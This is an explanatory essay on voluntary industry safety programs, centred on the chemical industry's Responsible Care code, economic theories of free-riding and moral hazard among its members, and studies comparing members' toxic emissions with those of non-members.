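# Voluntary industry safety programs and free-riding by their members

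## What voluntary safety programs are, and how Responsible Care began

A voluntary safety program is a code or set of commitments that firms choose to join and that goes beyond what the law requires. Industries usually write one when the public or the legislature has lost patience with them. Members promise to run their plants more carefully, cut pollution or tell their neighbours what their tanks contain, and in return they may display the program's badge. But members may end up no safer or cleaner than firms that stay out, and the badge may protect the worst members by making regulators, investors and the public less suspicious than they should be.

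Programs differ in who writes the rules and who checks compliance. In a trade-association code, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care, competing firms agree on rules through the same association that lobbies on their behalf. Governments also sponsor programs, such as Canada's Accelerated Reduction/Elimination of Toxics program, which was built around a list of 117 substances (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004, *Responsible Care*). The third type is the certified standard, in which a standards body publishes requirements and an independent auditor certifies any firm that meets them, whatever its industry. The best known is ISO 14001, the environmental-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization. Certification can become a condition of doing business. In 1999, Ford and General Motors announced that they would require their direct suppliers to be certified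 to ISO 14001.

In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the US had an environmental code. Most of them represented industries whose firms shared a bad reputation. Makers of bulk chemicals, oil and wood pulp sell mainly to other manufacturers, so the public hears about the hazards of their products and rarely notices the benefits. A few very large firms dominate each industry and take much of the blame when any firm has an accident. The drug industry, by contrast, had no plans for a code, even though Nash cites a 1998 estimate that side effects of medicines kill more than 100,000 Americans a year. It had no plans because patients feel the benefits of its products and its reputation didn't need repair.

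### Bhopal and a shared reputation

In December 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It was the most prominent of a series of disasters that included the explosion at Seveso in Italy and the contamination at Love Canal in the United States. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite polls in which favorable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavorable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. The figures come from the industry's trade association. Because they cover the whole decade, they can't show that Bhopal alone caused the fall.

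Dow Canada had already learned from its own polling why no company could fix this alone. In the early 1980s, it measured public opinion at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had views about Dow in particular, while those farther away judged it by their opinion of the chemical industry. A spotless plant therefore did almost nothing for Dow's reputation beyond its own neighbourhood. A shared reputation like this, which every firm relies on and any firm can damage, is called a reputation commons.

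An industry's reputation is a shared resource, like a fishing ground, but the two differ in how misuse does harm. Overfishing hurts fishermen whatever people believe about it, while King and Lenox argue that pollution hurts a chemical company only to the extent that it damages the industry's reputation. A trade association can defend that reputation by influencing perceptions while the pollution continues.

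The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association was the first to act, issuing a one-page, nonbinding statement of principles in 1979. Several members were still reluctant to sign, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use it as the standard of proper care after an accident. A dozen signed in 1983. The following year, with Bhopal in the news and a poll showing wide distrust of the industry, the association made commitment to the statement a condition of membership. Its leaders also hoped to avoid stricter regulation while the federal government was reviewing its law on environmental contaminants. Voluntary action that prevents or weakens a law is called pre-emption.

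According to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care Timeline*, the Canadians presented the idea to their US counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, in 1988. That association traced its origins to a handful of sulfuric acid producers in 1872 and had around 180 member firms by the late 1990s. It took its present name, the American Chemistry Council, in 2000.

Sources disagree about when Responsible Care began in the United States. According to a Chemical Manufacturers Association document, the board approved the program in September 1988 and the members adopted a bylaw change on October 30 of that year. King and Lenox write that the members ratified it in October 1989, so their statistics count firms as participants only from 1990. The association's own record is probably the better evidence for the date of the vote.

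### What members had to do

The US association required every member to adopt Responsible Care. The word "voluntary" therefore fits the program somewhat awkwardly, because companies that already belonged when it began could refuse the code only by leaving the association and losing its lobbying, market information and training.

Members accepted ten guiding principles. Some were broad aims, such as operating plants in a manner that protects the environment and the public. Others were closer to duties, such as reporting chemical hazards promptly to officials, employees, customers and the public. Beneath the principles came six codes, which covered:

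- community awareness and emergency response
- pollution prevention
- process safety
- employee health and safety
- distribution
- product stewardship, meaning the care a firm takes over a product after it leaves the plant

Together the codes contained over 100 management practices, which set procedures for firms to follow but no results they had to achieve. For instance, the pollution prevention code required members to keep reducing their wastes and releases, preferably by creating less waste, then by recycling, and lastly by treatment. Each member decided how large the reductions would be. King and Lenox note that a firm could comply by redesigning a production process or phasing out a solvent, but also by using less paper in its offices.

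Checking was also light. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. At first, members had no deadline for putting the practices in place, and only a consultant hired by the association to add up the assessments knew how any single member was doing. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Its stated policy was to revoke the membership of a company that persistently acted against the program, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had expelled no one.

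Part of the explanation is that antitrust rules limit how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. Trade associations also depend on dues, and a member that resents the pressure can leave. Nash reports that some firms apparently did resign when the association pressed them to improve.

Other associations went further. The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy chemicals from the large manufacturers and resell them, started its own code in 1991. In 1995 it expelled three firms that refused an outside review of their written policies, and it later expelled nine more that refused an on-site audit. Members had a commercial reason to accept outside audits. Manufacturers were already inspecting them under Responsible Care, each with its own checklist, and one common audit was less trouble than many separate ones.

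### From self-assessment to compulsory certification

The manufacturers gradually tightened their own program. In 1994 the association introduced an optional review in which a team of industry managers and outsiders, at least one of them from the local community, interviewed staff and walked around the plant. The team checked that procedures existed, such as a written plan for a transport accident, but did not judge whether they would work. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 for full implementation and began giving one of its own committees the names of members that were falling behind. By July 2000 about half the members had gone through the review.

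The association then announced third-party certification in 2002, in which an auditor from outside both the firm and the association checks compliance. Phillips, who was managing director of Responsible Care there, later said that performance had levelled off in some areas, that outsiders gave the program little credit and wanted independent oversight, and that the law had caught up. By her figures, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988 and only 25% did by 2002, which left little of the program meaningfully voluntary. Members fought over the change, objecting to the cost during a downturn and to yet another audit. Some also argued that nobody had shown that management-system approaches improve performance.

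The requirement was due to take effect at the start of 2005, according to *Caring about responsible care* (Basta, 2004), published a few months earlier. Auditing the plants took longer. By the spring of 2006, auditors had certified more than 50 company headquarters and an estimated 100 facilities, and the association expected about 300 facility certifications by the end of 2007. Studies whose data end before 2005 therefore cover Responsible Care only before outside checks became compulsory.

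Canada had brought in outside review about a decade earlier. The original Canadian program had six codes with 152 elements. From 1994, a team of industry experts, a representative of the program's national advisory panel and a local resident examined each company. Repeat visits every three years came later. Moffet and colleagues note that these reviewers were not independently licensed auditors and that they also looked at management systems more than at performance. The Canadian association did ask one member to leave for failing to carry out the public-outreach requirements. The Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care Commitments* (2025) now groups members' duties into three codes covering operations, stewardship and accountability. A new member has three years to implement them and pass a public verification.

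The current US rules keep the 2002 structure. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care* page, participation is mandatory for members and for affiliated companies, called Responsible Care Partners. The program now has twelve guiding principles and three required codes, covering product safety, process safety and security. Companies must also report their performance on environmental, health, safety and security measures and undergo a third-party audit.

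Members can seek certification to the program's own management-system specification or to RC14001, which adds Responsible Care's requirements to those of ISO 14001. A certificate lasts three years, according to BSI's *Chemical Responsible Care* page. The obligation covers members' US operations. Auditors certify a management system. The principles commit members to continual progress toward a goal of no accidents but do not specify how fast they must progress.

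### How members and outsiders can exploit a program

A company could join a voluntary safety program, print the program's logo on its trucks and file a favorable self-assessment every year without changing anything in its plant. Economists would call this shirking, and it is easy to do in a program that relies on members to assess themselves.

Free-riding by firms outside the program is a separate problem. A small firm that blends paint may never join or pay dues, yet it benefits when the public worries less about chemicals and legislators drop a bill. Nash and other writers on the subject often use "free-riding" for lagging members as well. Audits can catch only those members, because they don't cover firms that never joined.

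Adverse selection happens when poor performers join a program in disproportionate numbers. This may occur if the association admits every applicant, because a company with an old, leaky plant and angry neighbours has more to gain from the respectability of membership than a company nobody complains about.

Moral hazard arises after a firm joins. A company might join in good faith and then put off buying new pollution-control equipment, because inspectors and journalists now give it the benefit of the doubt and a leak would do it less harm than before. King and Lenox use the term more loosely, for any member that adopts the outward form of the code and skips the effort. The narrower sense is worth keeping separate because it means that joining makes the firm behave worse than it would have outside the program, whereas a member that merely shirks behaves as it did before.

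### Comparing members with non-members

The chemical industry is one of the few in which researchers can look for these effects in plant records. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic chemicals that manufacturing plants release each year. In the period that King and Lenox studied, the register covered more than two hundred chemicals. A plant had to report if it had ten or more full-time employees and, in a calendar year, made or processed 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or used more than 10,000 pounds of one. Because the register is older than Responsible Care, researchers can also see what the same plants released before the program began.

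The register has limits. It lists releases in pounds, but a pound of phosgene, a gas that armies have used as a weapon, is far more toxic than a pound of methanol. It also gives no production volumes, so a large, well-run plant can look worse than a small, careless one unless researchers account for plant size. To do this, King and Lenox had to match the entries with employee numbers from a commercial business database. Several of the six codes also dealt with matters that yearly emissions hardly reflect, such as emergency planning and community relations.

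The main difficulty is that firms choose whether to join, and better records would not change that. In King and Lenox's data for 1990, 130 of roughly 1,500 chemical firms belonged to Responsible Care, and these were large firms that owned about a third of the plants. If members later do better or worse than other firms, the cause may be the program or differences that existed before they joined. Attributing the effect of those earlier differences to the program is called selection bias.

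In a 2023 press release, for example, the American Chemistry Council said that the worker safety incident rate of Responsible Care companies was nearly five times better than that of US manufacturing and almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. The numbers may well be right, but big companies can afford safety departments, and these ones might have had fewer injuries than other companies even without the program.

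The bias can also make the program look less effective than it is. King and Lenox suggest that members may report their emissions more fully than outsiders do, and so look dirtier in 1990 than they were. These firms might already have made the cheap cuts, and with less left to cut, they would improve slowly even if Responsible Care was helping them.

Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as size and line of business. To remove unmeasured differences that stay constant over time, they can compare each firm with itself before and after it joins. This method can estimate the effect of joining only from firms that change status. Few firms do so in data that start in 1990, since membership grew only from 130 to 160 firms by 1996. The method also can't separate the effect of joining from the effect of a recent change inside the firm that led it to join. For example, a new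 chief executive who worries about safety might sign the code and buy new equipment in the same year, but would have bought the equipment anyway.

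## What economic and institutional theory predicts

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group will usually fail to provide something that benefits all of them, even when each would be better off if everyone contributed. An industry's shared reputation is an example, because a company that spends nothing on safety benefits from that reputation as much as one that spends millions.

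### Ten firms and a threatened law

Suppose an industry has ten identical firms. If none of them makes a real effort to improve safety, the legislature will certainly pass a law that costs each firm 20. Each firm that does make the effort spends 3 and lowers the probability of the law by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth only 2 to the firm (10% of 20), so it doesn't make the effort.

The same effort is worth 2 to each of the other nine firms, so the industry gains 20 when one firm spends 3. If all ten made the effort, the law would never pass and each firm would end up 17 better off than if none had. But each firm saves money by shirking, whatever it expects the others to do.

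A firm with more to lose may make the effort even if no other firm does. Suppose one of the ten is a giant with 40 at stake. Its own effort is worth 4 to it, so it pays the 3. King and Lenox describe Du Pont as such a firm, because it had so much at stake in the reputation of chemicals that it would gain by joining whatever other firms did. A firm's stake depends on its public image as well as its size. Clorox has a famous brand to protect, while General Electric makes a lot of chemicals but few people think of it as a chemical company. Even a giant can't protect the industry alone, however, since its effort in the example only cuts the probability of the law from 100% to 90%.

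A penalty could make the other nine comply. An ordinary firm gains 1 by shirking, because it avoids a cost of 3 but loses a benefit of 2. If the association catches a shirking member one time in four, the penalty must be at least 4 to cancel that gain. If it caught shirkers half the time, a penalty of 2 would be enough. Where members grade themselves and nobody inspects the plants, the chance of detection is close to zero and no realistic penalty is large enough.

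Olson's pessimism was once widely shared. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture or a fishery will ruin it unless the state or a private owner takes control. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), describe how the political scientist Elinor Ostrom changed many scholars' minds. She documented communities that managed forests, fisheries and groundwater themselves, and found that they could do so when users could negotiate rules, watch one another and enforce what they had agreed.

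Those communities had punishments that a trade association lacks. In some New England harbours, lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished, and at the medieval fairs of Champagne a judge could expel a trader who broke his word. Lenox (2003) points out in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that chemical companies are not allowed to destroy a rival's property or organise a boycott. Milder penalties are limited because a member can always resign, and would do so rather than accept a penalty greater than the value of its membership.

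### Improvement without formal penalties

Sociologists and some management scholars think that economists exaggerate the need for punishment. King and Lenox describe three ways a program might influence its members without punishing them, each of which would change a number in the ten-firm example.

Shaming adds an informal penalty. A chief executive will probably dislike having his company's poor results read out in front of his peers, even if the public never hears of them. The US chemical association held thousands of meetings a year and considered peer pressure its most effective tool. But peer pressure works only if members know which companies are lagging, and in the early years of Responsible Care they didn't.

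New norms could make managers want to do the work. Companies had traditionally thought only about what happened inside the factory fence, but the codes told them to consider a product's whole life and to treat the surrounding community as part of the business. If a firm's managers come to value running a clean plant for its own sake, and value it at more than 1, the firm makes the effort without any fine. Outsiders can hardly observe such a change directly, so the evidence for it has to come from what the plants do.

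Shared know-how makes the effort cheaper. At workshops, members exchange advice on what has worked, and each code lays out about fifteen practices that a company can copy. If a competitor's advice lowers the cost of cleaning up from 3 to below 2, the firm in the example will clean up out of self-interest. But if an improvement still costs a firm more than it brings in, knowing how to make it doesn't give the firm a reason to do so.

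The right remedy depends on why a member is failing to comply. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, note that small firms often join a program because a large customer insists, and then lack the staff or information to meet its requirements. A fine would not provide either, and training would do little for a large company that understands the code but has decided that ignoring it is cheaper.

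### When some firms do the work for all

In the ten-firm example, each firm makes the law a little less likely. The incentives change when the government sets a target and promises to act if the industry misses it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) models an industry that must cut its total emissions to a set level or pay a tax on every unit it emits.

The simplest case has two identical firms, each emitting 10 units and earning 100. Cutting emissions by one unit costs a firm 1 in profit, cutting by two costs 4 and cutting by four costs 16, so the cost per unit rises with the size of the cut. The regulator wants total emissions of 16. A tax of 4 per unit emitted would achieve this, because each firm would then cut its emissions to 8 units, earning 96 before tax and 64 after it.

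The firms can instead meet the target voluntarily. If both take part, they share the cuts and earn 96 each. If only one does, it has to cut to 6 units and earns 84, while the other cuts nothing and earns 100. The table gives firm A's profit first.

| | Firm B takes part | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A takes part** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| **Firm A stays out** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

B is better off staying out if A takes part (100 versus 96), and better off taking part if A stays out (84 versus 64). So one firm does all the work and the other free-rides. Neither wants to switch, and the firm that cleans up keeps doing so because it knows the tax will be imposed if it stops.

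Dawson and Segerson show that the same logic holds with more firms. The agreement settles at the smallest group for which joining is better than paying the tax. Any larger group would lose members, because one could leave without ending the agreement. In the smallest group, every member is needed, so all of them stay even without a fine. The industry can therefore meet the target despite the free-riding, but at a higher cost than necessary. In the two-firm case, combined profits before tax are 184 when one firm makes all the cuts and 192 when both share them, because deep cuts at one plant cost more than shallow cuts at two.

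A voluntary agreement can also fail to start. With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm that acted alone would earn 36, the same as under the tax. Each firm may then wait for the other to act, and the tax takes effect.

This result is encouraging for voluntary programs, but it depends on conditions that Responsible Care did not meet. The program set no target for the industry's total emissions, and no regulator had promised a particular tax if the industry missed one. Without a clear threshold, a company can't tell whether its withdrawal would make any difference. The model also assumes that members keep their commitments, so its only free-riders are firms that don't join. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, observed that no one had rigorously addressed the obvious need to enforce voluntary agreements.

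### Keeping the public from asking for a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models an earlier stage, when nobody has yet demanded a law. In the model, firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers look at the result and decide whether to organise and lobby for further cuts. If they do, both sides spend money on influence, and the resulting law depends on how much each has spent.

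Firms can pre-empt a strict law with a weaker voluntary measure because lobbying is expensive for consumers, who have to inform themselves, find one another and agree on what to ask for. Suppose, for illustration, that a law would be worth 10 to consumers and that getting it would cost them 4. A voluntary measure worth slightly more than 6 would then persuade them not to lobby.

The harder it is for consumers to organise, the less the firms need to offer to keep them from lobbying. If organising is hard enough, consumers would not lobby anyway, so the firms do nothing. If it is very easy, keeping consumers from lobbying may take such deep cuts that the firms would rather fight the law.

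Firms should therefore clean up more where the threat of regulation is greater. Maxwell and colleagues tested this using data on releases of 17 toxic chemicals between 1987 and 1992, and found lower releases per dollar of output in US states with more members of conservation groups. They tried to account for the possibility that pollution affects who joins such groups, but states with more members may also differ from other states in ways that statistical adjustment can't capture.

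Free-riding makes it harder for firms that can't coordinate to pre-empt a law through voluntary pollution cuts, since each would like its rivals to make them. Pre-emption is still possible if the necessary cut is small, because a firm may see that the law will pass unless it does its share. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that antitrust authorities should let competitors agree on voluntary pollution cuts.

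In this model, consumers are better off when firms head off a law with voluntary cuts than they would have been after a political fight. Consumers could still lobby, and the total cut would then be larger than if the firms had done nothing. If they choose not to, they must consider the voluntary cuts at least as good as what they would gain by lobbying.

The argument holds only if lobbying by one side has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. More importantly, it requires cuts that consumers can see and firms can't reverse, such as those from a new production process. If the public decides not to lobby because of a promise in a self-assessed code, and firms then break that promise, the public has given up the law it might have won and received nothing in return.

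### Why a bad reputation lasts

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) explains how members of a group come to share a reputation and why it is hard to repair. He wrote about individuals, with corruption as his main case, but Barnett and King note that management scholars have since applied the idea to industries.

Group reputations exist because outsiders see individual behaviour imperfectly, so they judge a member partly by his own record and partly by the records of other members. If they saw each member's behaviour perfectly, they would have no need to consider the group. But they must see some of it, or no member would have a reason to behave well.

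In Tirole's model, buyers repeatedly hire sellers and give each one either an important job, which earns the seller *B*, or a minor one, which earns him the smaller sum *b*. A seller who cheats gains an extra *G*. Some sellers never cheat, some always do, and the opportunists cheat when it pays. Buyers offer only minor jobs to anyone they know to have cheated. In the simplest version, a buyer learns of a seller's past cheating with probability *x*, however often he has done it. Where buyers trust sellers with clean records, an opportunist stays honest if

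*G* < *δx*(*B* − *b*)

where *δ* is the weight he gives to the next period. The left side is what cheating brings him now, and the right side is what he can expect to lose later through worse jobs. If the important job earns 10, the minor one 4, the chance of exposure is one half and *δ* is 0.9, cheating has to bring in more than 2.7 to tempt him.

If buyers distrust everybody, even a seller with a spotless record gets only the minor job. He then has nothing to lose by cheating, so the opportunists cheat, which justifies the distrust. Two groups made up of the same kinds of people can therefore settle into opposite habits, depending on their history.

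One bad episode can be enough to make buyers distrust a group they used to trust. Tirole imagines a single period in which cheating is so profitable that every seller does it. Those sellers now have records of cheating and keep doing it. Buyers can't tell honest newcomers from them, and if the group turns over slowly, buyers stay suspicious for so long that newcomers gain too little from staying honest. The newcomers cheat as well, and the next generation faces the same problem. A brief crackdown fails because buyers are still suspicious after it ends. Tirole offers this as an example and does not claim to have proved that bad reputations generally form faster than they fade.

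If the chemical industry was in this position after Bhopal, a company that improved its plants would have received little credit, and a short campaign would have changed nothing. The industry would have had to behave better for years, and its members would have needed some other reason to do so in the meantime.

The threat of expulsion may give members a reason to comply. Tirole gives the example of a firm that dismisses careless workers because its customers can't tell who made the product. Workers fear dismissal when the firm's good reputation lets it pay them well, but much less when its reputation is poor. Similarly, members of a trade association would fear expulsion least when membership carries little prestige, which is also when the association most needs discipline.

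### When a badge means something

Improving an industry's reputation helps members and non-members alike, so it gives no firm a special reason to join a program. Potoski and Prakash argue that a successful program also needs a benefit that only members can enjoy, as a club does. A golf club can keep non-members off the course, and within limits one member's game doesn't spoil another's. Similarly, a program can reserve its logo for members, and one company's use of the logo takes nothing away from the others. In return, members mainly have to do what the program requires.

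A company has difficulty earning a good reputation on its own because outsiders have little reason to believe what it says about itself. Lenox adds that outsiders can't make much sense of one company's figures without its competitors' figures to compare them with, and that publishing a record may attract activists by giving them something to examine. An industry program's rules are at least harder to rewrite than a single company's policy.

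Strict rules make a program's logo more meaningful, but they also raise the cost of joining and keep firms away. Lax rules attract more firms, which makes the logo better known, but once every firm has it, it no longer distinguishes any of them. LEED, a certification program for buildings, deals with this by awarding four grades, from basic certification to platinum. Coglianese and Nash's *Government Clubs* describes the same tension in programs run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. They found that the government programs that offered members the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members.

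Outsiders can learn something about a firm from its membership only if joining is worthwhile for good firms but not for bad ones. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) starts with a market in which customers can't see how cleanly a firm produces and don't believe uncertified claims. No firm in that market pays for cleaner production, because it couldn't charge more for the result. A club solves this problem if it monitors its members perfectly.

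Perfect monitoring is rare, so it helps to spell out what a less than perfect program needs. Suppose that the badge is worth 2 to any firm, and that meeting the standard costs a clean firm 1 and a dirty firm 3. If joining really means meeting the standard, the clean firm joins and the dirty one stays out. But a dirty firm that can join and skip the work gets the 2 for nothing. If audits catch it one time in four, it has to lose more than 8 when caught, counting the badge itself, or it will join anyway. A credible badge therefore requires three things:

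- The reward covers a good firm's cost of meeting the standard.
- The reward is smaller than a bad firm's cost of meeting it.
- A firm that joins without meeting the standard expects to lose more than it gains.

Outsiders also have to know that these conditions hold. Van 't Veld and Kotchen point out that when monitoring is imperfect, a club can grow too large for its standard to be credible, and that customers may or may not realise it. Customers have many programs to keep track of. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compares the rules of more than 400 programs, describes how weak monitoring lets members shirk even where standards are strong.

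A program's badge may also lose its meaning over time. Potoski and Prakash warn that a sponsor can earn a reputation for strict standards and then quietly relax them. Firms, in contrast, worry that the sponsor will tighten the rules once they have spent too much to leave.

Early Responsible Care did badly on these tests because it relied on self-assessments and expelled no members. Some companies may also have belonged only because they wanted the trade association's lobbying.

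### How the badge can become a shield

King and Lenox describe a weak program as a "smoke screen". Without a shared code, companies under pressure respond in different ways. One may publish its emissions, another may hire a safety director and a third may say nothing, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. Once the companies have all signed the same code, they all give the same response, and outsiders can no longer use it to tell them apart.

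The code can also help members defend themselves against lawsuits. After an accident, a company can argue in court that it followed accepted practice and so was not negligent. Lenox also warns that if members only have to do what other members do, accepted practice can decline as each of them does a little less.

Membership in a voluntary program can hide a company's poor performance only where outsiders can't measure it. The Toxics Release Inventory made plants' emissions public, so a chemical plant with high emissions should have found it harder to use Responsible Care membership to hide them than to hide, for instance, poorly maintained safety valves, which the inventory doesn't cover.

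The shield does more harm when it also influences inspectors. Suppose a firm can comply with an existing safety law at a cost of 1.5 or ignore it and risk a fine of 4. Inspectors visit with probability 0.5 and always notice a violation, so the expected fine is 2 and the firm complies. The firm then joins a voluntary program, which inspectors take as a good sign, and they lower the probability of a visit to 0.3. The expected fine falls to 1.2, less than the cost of complying, so the firm stops complying, which is moral hazard in the narrow sense. At the new inspection rate, the fine would have to exceed 5 to make the firm comply again.

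Bad firms might be the keenest to join, as the same example shows. A cleaner firm that can comply for 1 obeys the law inside or outside the program, so lighter inspections save it nothing in fines or compliance costs. The firm in the example saves 0.3 because it replaces a compliance cost of 1.5 with an expected fine of 1.2. A firm that would have to spend 3 to comply breaks the law either way, and membership saves it 0.8 by cutting its expected fine from 2 to 1.2. Adverse selection arises because worse firms gain more from the lighter inspections.

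An agency with few inspectors should send them where the danger is, so if members of a safety program really are safer, it makes sense to inspect other plants first. But relying on membership is a problem when unsafe firms can easily join.

### What to look for in the data

Olson's argument implies that the firms with the most at stake will join, meaning large, well-known companies whose main business is chemicals. Adverse selection implies that firms with dirtier plants than others in their line of business will join. King and Lenox point out that dirty firms might also join for a better reason, since they have the most to learn from other members. The presence of many dirty firms in the program would therefore not show why they joined, and their later behaviour would be more informative.

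If shaming, new norms or shared know-how work, members should improve faster than comparable non-members. Peer pressure should most affect the worst performers, because they endanger every member's reputation. Know-how might help companies more if they already have environmental staff who can use it. If members simply shirk, they should improve at the same rate as non-members, and if membership creates moral hazard, they should improve more slowly.

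Averages could hide some of this, because a program with both excellent and terrible firms could look ordinary in a comparison of means. Lenox divides members into leaders, who do the work, and laggards, who don't, and divides outsiders into free-riders and "loners", who improve their plants without joining.

Equal rates of improvement among members and non-members would be ambiguous for another reason. Responsible Care asked members to audit and train their suppliers and customers, so the program may have helped non-members improve too. Researchers can check whether the whole industry improved faster after the program began, but publicity from the Toxics Release Inventory could have produced the same acceleration. The inventory's first figures became public in June 1989, just as the US program was getting under way.

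The theories also differ on who gains protection. If a program repairs the industry's shared reputation, an accident at one chemical company should do less damage to the share prices of all the others, whether or not they belong. Only members should be protected if membership works like a club good. If membership shields firms from regulators, inspectors should visit members less often than their plants' records justify. To test this, researchers have to compare inspection records with what the plants actually did, because members may have earned the lighter treatment.

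## Responsible Care members' emissions compared with non-members'

Chemical companies both inside and outside Responsible Care cut their toxic emissions during the 1990s. King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. A later study estimated that members' pollution was about 16% higher than it would have been without the program. Both results depend heavily on which plants the researchers treated as comparable.

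### How King and Lenox measured pollution

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They began with 4,221 chemical plants in the Toxics Release Inventory and dropped those they couldn't match with employee records. They also left out ten members, some of them oil companies, that produced no chemicals themselves.

King and Lenox counted the 246 chemicals that stayed on the register throughout and weighted each by its toxicity. The weights come from federal rules on accidental spills, which set the amount of each chemical that triggers emergency action. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. Toxicity scales differ considerably, and this one had a correlation of only 0.43 with a newer scale that the Environmental Protection Agency was developing.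 The findings didn't change when King and Lenox used a third scale, based on harm to humans alone.

King and Lenox then allowed for a plant's size and products by estimating, for each narrow sector and year, how much a plant with a given number of workers would normally emit. A plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus that estimate, measured in standard deviations. Suppose that paint plants with 200 workers normally emit 1,000 weighted pounds, with a standard deviation of 500. A paint plant of that size emitting 1,500 pounds scores +1. If its score falls to +0.8 the following year, its relative improvement is 0.2. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

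This measure shows whether a plant is improving relative to its competitors. If every paint plant halves its emissions, no plant's score changes, so a firm can cut its pollution every year without improving its score.

### Dirtier firms were likelier to be members

In 1990, Responsible Care members had higher relative emissions than non-members of similar size, focus on chemicals and public profile. King and Lenox measured public profile by asking business students whether they recognised each company's name or brands. Members were also larger, better known, more focused on chemicals and more likely to work in dirtier sectors. That fits Olson's argument that the firms with the most at stake will join.

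1990 is a poor year to test for adverse selection, even though the higher emissions look like it, because most of these companies had joined the trade association before it had a safety program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of the later study, reports that firms that already belonged in 1988 and 1989 owned 89% of the member plants in its data. A heavily polluting company that had joined years earlier for the lobbying can't have joined to protect its reputation through Responsible Care.

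Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996, which provide a better test, were also dirtier than firms that stayed out, although the difference was barely statistically significant. But the companies that left the program in those years were also dirtier than non-members. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations.

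### Did members catch up?

King and Lenox first used an ordinary regression to compare members' and non-members' rates of improvement between 1990 and 1996. This estimates the difference in improvement between members and non-members with the same relative emissions at the start of the year and similar size, sector, focus and visibility. They then repeated the analysis with fixed effects, which compare each firm with itself over time.

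The table gives the estimated difference in yearly relative improvement. A negative number means members improved more slowly. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, ordinary regression | −0.045 | −0.072 to −0.018 |
| Firms, fixed effects | −0.070 | −0.148 to +0.008 |
| Plants, ordinary regression | −0.021 | −0.037 to −0.005 |
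| Plants, fixed effects | −0.009 | −0.050 to +0.032 |

In the ordinary regressions, members improved more slowly than non-members, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It is small, though, since the standard deviation of firms' yearly improvement was about 0.40, roughly nine times the firm-level gap.

With fixed effects, neither estimate is statistically significant. The firm-level gap grew, but so did its uncertainty, because so few companies joined or left the program. King and Lenox therefore call the hypothesis that members improved less "weakly supported". They are more confident that membership didn't speed up improvement, since all four estimates are negative, but the plant-level range includes a modest benefit.

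Another reason for caution about the ordinary regressions is that the gap between members and non-members appears mostly because the regressions adjust for members' higher starting emissions. Firms with higher emissions usually improved faster the next year, so members should have improved faster than non-members. In the raw data, the two groups improved at nearly the same pace, with a correlation of −0.004 between membership and relative improvement.

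Whether that counts against members depends on why dirty firms usually improve. King and Lenox mention pressure on poor performers, cheap improvements that these firms haven't yet made, and luck. A plant that has an accidental release one year will look better the next without doing anything. If members scored badly for a lasting reason, such as more complex plants, then less of their poor score was bad luck and there was less reason to expect them to catch up. Fixed effects deal with this problem but rely on very few firms.

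### What changed after 1990

King and Lenox ran a separate test on absolute emissions to see whether the industry improved faster after Responsible Care began. They measured improvement as the yearly cut in a firm's weighted emissions, as a percentage of the average of the two years, so a drop from 110 to 90 counts as 20%. They compared 1987-1989 with 1990-1996, and for the earlier period they counted firms as members if they belonged to the trade association.

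The results, in percentage points, show how much faster each group improved after 1990 than before.

| | Non-members | Members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, ordinary regression | 10.8 | 1.7 | 9.1 |
| Firms, fixed effects | 11.9 | 1.1 | 10.8 |
| Plants, ordinary regression | 13.1 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Plants, fixed effects | 19.3 | 10.7 | 8.6 |

The difference is statistically significant in every row, including those with fixed effects. The fixed-effects estimates are more reliable here because they don't depend on firms joining or leaving the association. A company that was a member throughout has data from before and after the program began, so its rate of improvement in the two periods can be compared.

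King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than before. Their firm-level results support this, but their plant-level results show members' improvement rising by 5.7 to 10.7 points a year. Firms with many plants count for more in the plant-level figures, so the largest members may have started improving faster while smaller ones didn't. Either way, non-members' improvement sped up more than members' did.

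To blame the program for members' slower improvement, one has to assume that the two groups would otherwise have sped up equally. They had improved at about the same pace before 1990, which is some reassurance, but that comparison covers only three years of data. A more serious problem is that the Toxics Release Inventory was attracting publicity at the same time. Du Pont was used to questions about pollution, but a small resin maker might never have faced one until a local newspaper printed its emissions. If publicity had more effect on firms that had previously escaped attention, non-members would have sped up more even without Responsible Care.

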